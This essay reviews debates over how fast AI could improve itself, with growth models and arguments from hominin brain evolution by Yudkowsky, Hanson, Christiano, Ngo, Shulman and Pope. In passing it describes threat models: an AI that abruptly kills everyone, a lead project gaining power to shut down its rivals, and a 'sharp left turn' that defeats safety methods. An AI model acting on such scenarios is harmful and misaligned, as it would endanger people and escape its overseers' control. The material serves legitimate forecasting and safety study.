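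Evolution entered the discussion through research on artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within 50 to 100 years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. Their closest existing example was the computer virus, which copies itself, stores a description of itself and draws on its host's energy. But random changes almost always broke the viruses of the time, so they evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them.

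Farmer, a physicist, and Belin, a lawyer, expected later organisms to take partial control of their own reproduction. Their evolution would then involve Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive improvements that a parent acquired during its lifetime. If a guppy learns a maze, its offspring must still learn it themselves, but a program can copy what it has learned into its successors. It can also design changes instead of relying on chance mutations. Farmer and Belin concluded that such evolution would be extremely rapid.

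Lo and Zhao (2026) formalise part of this prediction in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best behaviour starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start. This is a good reason to expect artificial organisms to evolve faster than animals, but not yet a reason to expect their evolution to keep accelerating, because a process can run a thousand times as fast as natural selection and still run at a constant speed.

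### Yudkowsky's argument from hominin brains

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later republished. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden self-improvement. Yudkowsky's paper of the same year gives the fullest version of his side, and its central argument runs like this:

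1. Hominin brains kept improving for millions of years without any sign that each further improvement needed much more selection.
2. The process that improved them, natural selection, is a weak optimiser that worked in the same way throughout.
3. An AI that can redesign itself would use each gain in intelligence to find the next.
4. Its intelligence should therefore grow at an accelerating pace, unless it is too weak to make useful improvements at all.

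The evidence for steady returns to selection comes partly from timing. By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *H. erectus* from *H. sapiens*. If each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the later interval should have been much longer. Yudkowsky himself objects that the named fossils are arbitrary markers and that the dates don't show how much cognition improved between them.

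He adds that a single species now dominates the way of life that depends on intelligence. If improvement had become steadily harder, the leader should have slowed down and others caught up. Chimpanzees should have had time to reach a simple form of language while hominins were slowly turning theirs into a complex one. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has pulled far ahead of the rest.

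This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap was much narrower until recently. Several large-brained species, including Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago. The gap is wide now in large part because the others went extinct, which can happen whether returns are rising or falling.

The standard rules for how helpful mutations spread offer further support. If the typical advantage from a brain improvement fell from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, a mutation's chance of spreading to everyone would fall from 6 per cent to 0.06 per cent. In a population of 100,000, the time to spread would rise from about 768 generations to about 77,000, nearly the whole two million years of brain growth. Since brains did keep improving, Yudkowsky infers that each successful mutation must have brought a substantial advantage.

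That inference holds for improvements that had to spread one after another. It is less convincing for a trait such as brain size, which probably depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, as the number of years people spend in school does. The average for such a trait can rise through slight changes in how common the variants are, even if none spreads to everyone.

Even where the mutations did bring large reproductive advantages, they may have added little to intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes this for runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverest, so a tiny gain in cleverness leads to many more offspring. An AI working on a problem in biology gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better than its neighbour. To whatever extent sexual selection was at work, extrapolating from human evolution would therefore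 overestimate the returns to improvements in AI.

He could have applied this concession more widely. In Gavrilets and Vose's contests between males, and when groups fight over a fixed supply of food, the reward also depends only on being ahead of a rival. How much to discount the human record therefore depends on which feedback loops shaped the brain, and researchers have not settled that.

Yudkowsky also draws on the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent, and additional thinking were worth little, selection would favour saving the energy and brains would shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so he concludes that better designs made extra brain tissue more valuable. But growth can have other explanations. In González-Forero's simulation, brains doubled in size while the returns to learning stayed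 fixed.

The claim that natural selection is a weak optimiser is easier to defend. Selection has no foresight, so it can't plan several changes that are useful only in combination. For example, it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-formed wheel is of little use to an animal. A programmer can design hundreds of interacting parts in a day, while one mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread. Yudkowsky calls selection constant in the sense that its methods did not change, even if its focus on intelligence increased.

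A weak process can still achieve a lot if it operates on a large enough scale. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. But before farming, all living humans together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the animal total, so the last stage, from ape to human, used very little of evolution's search. This favours Yudkowsky's view that the stage was not especially hard, although it began with an ape brain that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

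### What happens when output feeds back into effort

The third step, in which an AI applies its gains to itself, has very different effects depending on how quickly returns diminish. A simple model makes this exact. Let E be all the effort put into improving a system so far, and I the capability this has produced:

I = E^r

The returns exponent r is the number of times capability doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. At r = ½, effort must quadruple for capability to double. At r = 2, doubling the effort quadruples capability.

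If effort comes from outside at a steady rate, as under constant selection, then E rises in a straight line. In a self-improving system, capability itself supplies the effort:

dE/dt = I = E^r

This is the growth law that Eigen and Schuster used for molecules, with r in place of p. Starting from E = 1, it has these solutions:

- r below 1: E = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)), which is polynomial growth;
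- r = 1: E = e^t, which is exponential growth;
- r above 1: E = (1 − (r − 1)t)^(−1/(r − 1)), which is hyperbolic growth and reaches infinity at t = 1/(r − 1).

The table compares the resulting capability I with what steady outside effort, dE/dt = 1, would achieve.

| r | Steady effort, t = 0.9 | Feedback, t = 0.9 | Steady effort, t = 10 | Feedback, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6 |
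| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 100 | 121 | infinite since t = 1 |

Feedback speeds up improvement in every row, but at r = ½ it only turns a flattening curve into a straight line. The system keeps improving itself forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In practice, a limit the formula leaves out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments, would stop hyperbolic growth before it reached infinity.

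Yudkowsky gives a more extreme illustration. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 36 months, after which speed would be infinite. He considers this a useful hint that researchers who speed themselves up should break the old trend, but he doesn't offer it as a forecast.

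The time each cycle takes also matters. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects fast growth from an AI partly because it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

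In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort applied to improving a system and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In the model above, recalcitrance rises with capability when r is below 1, stays constant when r is 1 and falls when r is above 1. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. The same objection applies to the symbol I, and it becomes serious when someone tries to estimate r from skulls.

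### Which step the fossils could support

The fossil record bears on only the first step of the argument, that returns do not diminish strongly. If capability rose linearly under constant selection, r is 1. If it rose somewhat faster, r is above 1, and a self-improving system with the same returns would grow hyperbolically. Yudkowsky reads the record as showing a rise that was linear or moderately faster than linear.

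This reading requires knowing how strong selection was. Suppose capability rose linearly, but selection for intelligence kept strengthening, so that cumulative selection grew as the square of time. Then capability grew only as the square root of cumulative selection, and r is ½. Yudkowsky believes that selection did strengthen, which lowers the r that can be inferred from his evidence. He answers that a great deal of selection at steady returns may then have produced a larger gap between chimpanzee and human minds than the dates suggest. This is possible, but it cannot be confirmed from fossils.

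The scale used to measure capability matters just as much. If capability is proportional to the square of brain volume, r is twice what it would be if capability were proportional to brain volume itself. The relevant scale for the feedback equation is how much a mind contributes to improving minds, and *H. erectus* contributed nothing.

Much of what humans achieve may also come from a one-time gain. People share knowledge through language, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. If crossing the threshold of language produced most of the difference, a further increase in intelligence needn't bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but replies that a species as young as ours has probably only just crossed the threshold, and that AI systems able to copy skills directly from one another could go much further. Large gains may therefore remain, but his reply doesn't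 show that the next ones will come as easily as the last.

Yudkowsky also draws an inference from evolution to engineering. Evolution took far longer to produce *H. erectus* than to get from there to *H. sapiens*, so he would be astonished if people took longer to get from an AI at the level of *H. erectus* to one at the level of *H. sapiens* than they had taken to build the first. He acknowledges that the relative difficulty of the two stages might be different for engineers, but sees no evidence that it would be. Fossils can't settle this, because they are evidence only of how hard each stage was for natural selection.

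Self-improvement, the decisive step, has no precedent in the fossil record. As Yudkowsky himself observes, natural selection did not use the intelligence of *H. erectus* to choose the next mutations. In the feedback theories of human evolution, intelligence changed how strongly selection favoured more of it, whereas in Good's feedback, intelligence itself designs the improvements. Evidence for the first kind of feedback is therefore not evidence for the second, and any estimate of r for AI has to come from AI research.

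### Hanson's small insights

Hanson also expected machines to speed up growth enormously. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson listed four earlier jumps in the growth rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he projected that the economy would double every one to four weeks or so after the next jump. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else.

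Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to improve one another, keeps the best improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had never made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues that this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and these accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

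In the model, E is then a property of the whole community. A team that supplies 1 per cent of the effort and doubles its output raises the total by only 1 per cent. Progress may accelerate for everyone without any single team pulling far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a weak feedback loop. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly more effective, but the programmer's brain stays the same. An AI that improves its own design changes the designer itself. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams do. Engelbart's example shows that a good idea for mutually improving tools is not enough, but it can't rule out a stronger loop.

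### Why chimpanzees could not copy

Hanson's other main objection concerns displacement. When human ancestors acquired a useful change to the brain, other apes could not obtain the gene, so the change could spread only as humans did. Firms and countries can imitate each other, hire each other's staff and buy each other's products. Hanson observes that one form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth early on, while farming and industry had far less unequal results. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. By his account, shared standards and suppliers should narrow the gaps between competitors, and legal barriers to sharing should widen them.

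In the growth model, whether an AI developer's lead grows depends on both r and copying. At r = 1, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent. At r = 2, if one developer's cumulative effort starts at 1.1 and a rival's at 1.0, the first is 121 times as capable as the rival by time 0.9. But if every result leaks immediately, both developers draw on the same pool of effort and the gap disappears, however large r is.

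Yudkowsky partly accepts the point about copying. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could import existing knowledge. He also agrees that chimpanzees would not have fallen so far behind if human genes had leaked to them. But he describes conditions in which AI developers would resemble species more than countries: their systems are so different that improvements don't transfer, they keep their research secret, and progress is so fast that rivals have no time to copy. A project that began only seven days ahead might then gain enough power to shut its competitors down.

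He expected a single leader mainly because he expected very large returns to self-improvement. The rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers shared their improvements, made him take the alternative more seriously. His answer on locality therefore depends on a high r, which the hominin record doesn't establish.

His stronger reply is that even if AI systems freely copy improvements from one another, nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Copying could keep rival developers level with each other while humans as a whole fell behind AI, as chimpanzees fell behind humans.

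### An outcome that every observer sees

Both sides of the debate took for granted that human evolution is informative about how hard intelligence is to produce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument of this kind, that because evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to do it more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom examined a flaw in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely that was.

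Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from a suitable group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the discovery doesn't favour either hypothesis. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. This makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more probable, almost regardless of the biological evidence. It also makes it almost certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if that had any chance of being true to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that is useful even without the self-indication assumption.

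One source of evidence is intelligence that evolved outside our own line of descent, since human observers could have existed without it. Octopuses remember, communicate visually and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities independently. These cases make it unlikely that the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal depends on extraordinary luck.

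The inference is uncertain because nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once, so some improbable feature of the common ancestor could have helped all its descendants. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't lead to human-level intelligence. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence either way, because humans are already the dominant tool-users and would probably have prevented another species from taking that role.

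The other source is timing. A step is "hard" if evolution would typically need longer than the planet's habitable period to complete it. The chance that a step with an expected wait of T happens in any short interval is proportional to 1/T. If we look only at planets where the step did happen, this factor cancels out, so a step that should take ten billion years and one that should take a trillion appear equally quick. Observers therefore can't infer how difficult a hard step was from its date, but they can estimate how many such steps there were.

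The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that finish as early as ours is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ

This gives 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty, and practically rules out a history with hundreds of hard steps. The steps should also be spread across the whole period, and the six million years since the split from chimpanzees are a very small part of it. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of human intelligence, the chance that another fell within those six million years is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step occurred in that time.

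Yudkowsky goes further and considers the time from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens* too short to have included any very improbable evolutionary step. That follows if such a step was possible only for an animal already like *Australopithecus*, because such animals would typically have waited hundreds of millions of years for it. If many earlier animals could have taken the step, our lineage may simply be the one that happened to take it.

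This evidence makes it unlikely that the evolution from ape to human required a long series of improbable accidents. It doesn't show that r was above 1, because evolution could have reliably produced human intelligence even with diminishing returns all the way.

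## Whether evolution was selecting for intelligence at all, 2018 to 2023

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument compares the growth of hominin intelligence with the amount of selection that produced it. The comparison works only if selection was acting on the relevant abilities the whole time. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that it wasn't, which would make the jump in human intelligence poor evidence about how smoothly AI will improve. Much of the later debate was about why other animals have so little culture.

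### What chimpanzees had to be good at

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) addresses the objection that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after only a few million years of separate evolution. Christiano replies that a chimpanzee's life hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Selection could therefore leave chimpanzees a few simple changes away from being much better at these things, because those changes would not have given any individual more offspring. He adds that even among human ancestors, intelligence mainly benefited groups, and individuals gained very little from passing on knowledge.

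Once learning and technology begin to affect reproduction, however, selection can improve them quickly. Christiano claims more generally that the traits evolution is selecting for change gradually, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. If a simple change would make a system far more useful, some developer has probably already made it, so easy improvements never accumulate in large numbers.

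Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight, which could happen only because its managers had ignored sales for years.

The smooth growth that Christiano predicts would still be fast. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now takes about 25 years to double, growing 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. When he debated the subject with Yudkowsky in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, doubles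 it again after perhaps six months, and then again after three more.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected growth to become explosive, but they disagreed about whether the world would see much acceleration beforehand. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. Christiano, according to Astral Codex Ten, still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

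Christiano also set a limit on how much the human case could prove. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance, before anyone looked at human history, that selection would shift in the way he describes and produce a jump. Then even someone who thinks intelligence improves as smoothly as other technologies should have given a human-like jump a probability of at least 40 per cent. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds in favour of the rival theory, that intelligence naturally improves in jumps, by at most

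1 / P

where P is the chance of such a shift. For P = 0.4 the limit is 2.5, and for P = 0.05 it is 20. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away an awkward fact often deserve a low prior probability. This one seems to deserve a fairly high one, because there are independent reasons to believe it. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, for example, learning ability brought no benefit for thousands of generations and then rose rapidly once it did.

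### Ngo's three explanations

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He observed that chimpanzees have good memories and considerable social skills, but lack anything like a language. He considered three explanations for why other animals never developed advanced cultural skills, and gave a rough probability that each was the most important:

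- These skills are not very useful to an animal whose other mental abilities are well below the human level (40 per cent).
- They would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them (45 per cent).
- They are too complex for such an animal to acquire (15 per cent).

Only a lack of direct selection clearly supports Christiano. A jump could occur even under constant selection for usefulness if culture becomes useful only above some level of general ability, perhaps because accurate copying makes traditions last much longer. It could also occur if complex skills such as language become easy to acquire once simpler ones are in place. In either case, an AI developer could try for years to add an important skill, fail, and then succeed rapidly once the system's other abilities had improved enough.

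Selection might fail to favour language because a speaker needs a listener, and a listener needs some protection from lies. Ngo doubted that this was the whole explanation, because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often beginning among close relatives. He nevertheless gave this explanation the highest probability because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills. At 25 years a generation, 3,000 years is 120 generations, not many more than in the Illinois maize experiment, in which breeders quadrupled the oil content. Nobody has tried to breed an animal for culture, though, so the chimpanzee result is a guess.

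Ngo also doubted that developers would keep finding every simple change that makes AI much more useful, and put his confidence in this at 30 per cent. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Such oversights may matter more as computers improve, because an idea that makes better use of computing power produces a bigger jump if it is found late, when far more power is available.

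Another problem is that developers do not design most of what a neural network does. They choose a task and a training method, and training shapes the network's internal workings, which developers understand poorly. A developer may want a useful assistant but only be able to train for something easier to measure, such as predicting text. Useful skills then arise as by-products, much as technology did in human evolution, and Christiano expects abrupt change in by-products.

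Ngo gave even odds that some simple change would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. One reader pointed out that if Christiano's argument needs both this and constant attention from developers, it has only a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo had become only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He explained that he was no longer confident an argument was about the right question after so many steps.

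Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought Ngo had indeed picked the wrong question. Humans evolved from apes, so changes of this kind must exist. He also thought it mattered little whether developers are better than evolution at finding improvements. Even if they were equally bad at it, he would expect smoother progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He compared evolution to himself studying physics and later switching to abstract algebra. His physics training would let him learn algebra unusually fast, which would look like a sudden leap. It would be odd to conclude that he had been learning algebra inefficiently before, since he hadn't been trying to learn it.

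To separate their views, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than human ancestors had. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting the monkeys to improve in jumps too.

Shah's version is the stronger form of Christiano's argument because it doesn't require developers to be especially clever. It still depends on how closely they can select for usefulness. Companies continually choose which models to sell, partly by how useful customers find them. But they choose among finished models, so this selection can't prevent a training run from producing a model much more useful than its predecessor.

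### Yudkowsky's answer: nobody selected for nuclear engineering

Yudkowsky accepts that selection in chimpanzees did not favour technology, but points out that it never favoured nuclear engineering in humans either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. Since natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, he infers that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can make it capable of a huge range of new tasks. This would be a fact about which minds are possible, whatever selection favoured, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

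The human case shows that such general minds can exist, but it is weaker evidence that developers will get there in one step. By the rules for how mutations spread, more than a hundred helpful mutations could have spread one after another since the split from chimpanzees six million years ago, and a hundred modest steps over that time can look like a leap in hindsight. Yudkowsky concedes that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are selecting for general ability, as AI developers do.

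Yudkowsky's other objection is to Christiano's expectation that before any AI transforms the world, a slightly worse one will transform it almost as much. He replies that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but nothing close to 10 per cent of the human impact. He again compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a 0.2 per cent difference in the design can decide whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about a 22,000th of what it was after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period.

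The comparison also supports Christiano, because a reaction that has only just crossed the threshold grows slowly. With a factor of 1.001, it takes 693 generations to double. How sudden the growth is depends on how long a generation lasts and how quickly the factor keeps rising. In the chat, Christiano argued that a new process should overtake an old one when the two are equally fast, as cultural evolution did with biological evolution, so there is no reason for it to be enormously faster at that moment. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory the two had been equally fast. Christiano gave no date, and it would be hard to find one because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two speeds.

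Attempts to convert evolutionary time into AI time have a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky notes that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, and suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries matching 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like apes and humans then correspond to about one year, and Yudkowsky's 10,000 years to about 12 hours. Alexander calls this conversion very unlikely and forced, and was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

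### Shulman on why most animals stay unintelligent

Christiano's argument doesn't explain why intelligence brought most animals so little benefit. Carl Shulman, who had earlier worked with Nick Bostrom on how likely intelligence was to evolve, offered an explanation in 2023. In the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what primate evolution implies for AI. Shulman thinks an animal can become more intelligent by growing a larger brain and spending longer learning to use it, much as developers can build a larger AI model and train it for longer. But a larger brain and longer learning take energy and time that the animal could otherwise put into digestion, fighting disease or having young sooner.

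The time is especially expensive for an animal that is likely to die young. If the chance of dying in each period is d, the chance of surviving a childhood of n periods is

(1 − d)ⁿ

Shulman gives the example of a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months. Only one in 1,024 such animals would survive ten of these periods. The table compares this animal with a safer one, and with an AI whose training costs about the same amount in each period.

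| Periods spent learning | Survivors, 50% risk per period | Survivors, 1% risk per period | Cost of AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 10 |

If the vulnerable animal lengthened its childhood from one period to ten, its chance of surviving to adulthood would fall by a factor of 512. To compensate, what it learned would have to give each survivor 512 times as many offspring. The safer animal would need only about 10 per cent more. This is why a long childhood is an option for a large, long-lived ape but not for a mouse.

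Developers can train a model for ten times as long by paying roughly ten times as much, whereas an animal may be killed by a predator before it finishes learning. Shulman also cites Chinchilla, a study by the AI company DeepMind of how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training. By that standard, he says, a brain as large as a human's should have many millions of years of education, so all animals are badly undertrained.

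In his account, human ancestors entered a niche where the benefits of intelligence kept increasing. The core was the cultural loop that Laland and Henrich describe, in which language and technology gave people more to learn and more people to learn it from. Hunting and fire helped feed larger brains, and people became more inclined to copy one another and to keep playing and learning as adults. All this made further investment in brains and childhood worthwhile.

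As in the models of Neanderthal replacement, larger populations preserve more skills. Shulman cites research, which he attributes to the economist Michael Kremer, on regions that had little contact with each other for thousands of years. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia, the largest of them, and people in isolated Tasmania lost some of their fishing techniques. Other primates also invent techniques, such as fishing for termites with sticks, but they rarely teach them and often lose them. At some point, human ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them.

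Patel asked why, if intelligence was so valuable, evolution hadn't made everyone a genius. Shulman answered that in recent human history the benefits and drawbacks of more intelligence seem to have been nearly equal. For most of history people often died of infection or famine, so someone whose body put less energy into the brain and more into the immune system might well have had more surviving children. New harmful mutations also appear in every generation, and selection most quickly removes those that reduce survival the most. If resistance to malaria saved more lives than slightly better planning did, mutations that impaired the brain would have persisted longer than those that weakened that resistance.

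He supports this with a calculation. Among people today, the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.25 to 0.3. If doubling brain size is an increase of about eight standard deviations, the lower correlation predicts a gain of 8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points. The brain would then use about 40 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. The calculation extends the correlation far beyond the observed range and assumes that larger brains cause the difference in ability. Still, it makes it plausible that a hungry population would do better without the extra brain. Trends in ancient DNA, which imply a rise of perhaps two IQ points in 10,000 years, also fit a near balance between the benefits and drawbacks of greater intelligence.

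This balance limits the runaway claim, because larger brains should have become increasingly advantageous if selection for intelligence had still been reinforcing itself. It suggests that the disadvantages had grown to match the benefits, as they do for learning ability in the saturation phase of Gavrilets and Vose's model. An earlier runaway could have ended this way, so the balance doesn't rule one out.

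Patel concluded that the pressures that kept animals from becoming more intelligent don't apply to AI. Shulman agreed, because developers train AI in an economy that pays for mental work. This is a good reason to think machines can go beyond the point where human brains stopped growing, but it isn't a reason to expect progress to accelerate, because each further unit of training may bring smaller gains. Shulman bases his forecast of acceleration on separate data about how much research each doubling of computing power has required.

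### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Shulman's comparison between larger brains and larger AI models draws on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. She dissolves brains into a uniform soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. A whole chimpanzee brain has an estimated 28 billion neurons.

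She found that larger rodent brains have larger, more widely spaced neurons, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size as the brain grows. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would therefore need a brain weighing about 35 kg. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of that weight.

The human brain is clearly unusual in its size relative to the body. Miller and colleagues found that it is more than three times as large as expected for a primate of our body weight. Herculano-Houzel replies that great apes are the exceptions, with unusually large bodies for their brains. Miller and colleagues' finding concerns how large a brain an animal of a given size has, so it is compatible with the finding about how many neurons fit into a brain of a given size.

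Researchers also disagree about whether all parts of the brain grew in proportion. In 2016 Herculano-Houzel's group reported that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in humans and in most other primates they examined. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues measured volume and found that the region's share of the cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. This difference is modest compared with the threefold growth of the whole brain. However, counting neurons can't detect changes in how they connect.

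Neuron count alone doesn't explain human abilities. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but only about 6 billion are in the cortex. A 2014 study estimated that a pilot whale's neocortex has 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as a human's, although Herculano-Houzel has questioned the method. Shulman points out that whales have no hands, so they have fewer ways to benefit from a large brain.

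A comparison among primates is more useful for the debate about takeoff. Rhesus monkeys have about 6 billion neurons. Chimpanzees have 4.4 times as many as rhesus monkeys, and humans have 3.1 times as many as chimpanzees, but only humans have built spaceships. If brains simply do more as they grow, something else must explain why the second increase had so much more effect than the first.

### Pope on culture as a one-time opening

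Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the explanation is that people began to pass on what they had learned. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden increase in the generality of AI that would make existing safety methods fail. It won a first prize in a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

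Pope starts from the difference in speed between learning and evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the species. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it adds the equivalent of 120,000 adjustments per generation, so knowledge can accumulate around 100,000 times faster than genes can improve.

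The exact figure means little, because a change in one person's brain and a shift in the genes of a whole population aren't comparable. But the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off. Individual brains could improve gradually, as Pope thinks they did, and human achievements would still grow rapidly once culture could retain what those brains learned.

He argues that AI developers have no such gap left to close. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, after testing their methods on small ones. To imitate evolution, they would have to give a learning system billions of times more computing power than the process that designs it, delete nearly everything the system learned and then start again. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old work would save little computing power. If each model takes ten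 times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 11 per cent (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) of what the latest one needs.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that animals had many ways of passing on what they learned long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, some parents teach, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which could help with imitation. If a way to pass on knowledge already existed and was so valuable, it is strange that no other animal made more use of it. Kulveit suspects that something else changed, such as the appearance of symbolic language, and that nobody understands the change well enough to say whether AI could undergo a similar one.

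Pope replied that in other animals these channels give each generation a fixed advantage, while human culture keeps adding to what the previous generation knew. A simple calculation shows how small the difference between the two cases might be. Let K be the number of skills a group has, p the share that it passes on, i the number of skills each generation invents from nothing, and a the number of further inventions that each existing skill makes possible. The next generation then has

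K′ = (p + a)K + i

If i = 1 and a = 0.05, the number of skills levels off at 100 when p is 0.94. When p is 0.96, it never levels off, and in the long run it grows by 1 per cent a generation. Two groups can therefore both copy well even though only one has a culture that keeps growing. Better teaching, language, contact with more people or anything else that raises p or a could carry a group over the threshold. Pope's account of the jump therefore doesn't require other animals to lack culture, and Kulveit is right that it leaves the original cause open.

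Kulveit also doubted that AI training had used up its easy gains. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could learn something new from a user during a conversation, but it lost what it had learned when the user opened a new one, as Pope says animals lose what they learn. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, noted that the language models of the time couldn't teach themselves as people do, and expected later ones to do so. Pope answered that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. This is easy in chess and in checking mathematical proofs, but hard in judging scientific theories or military strategies.

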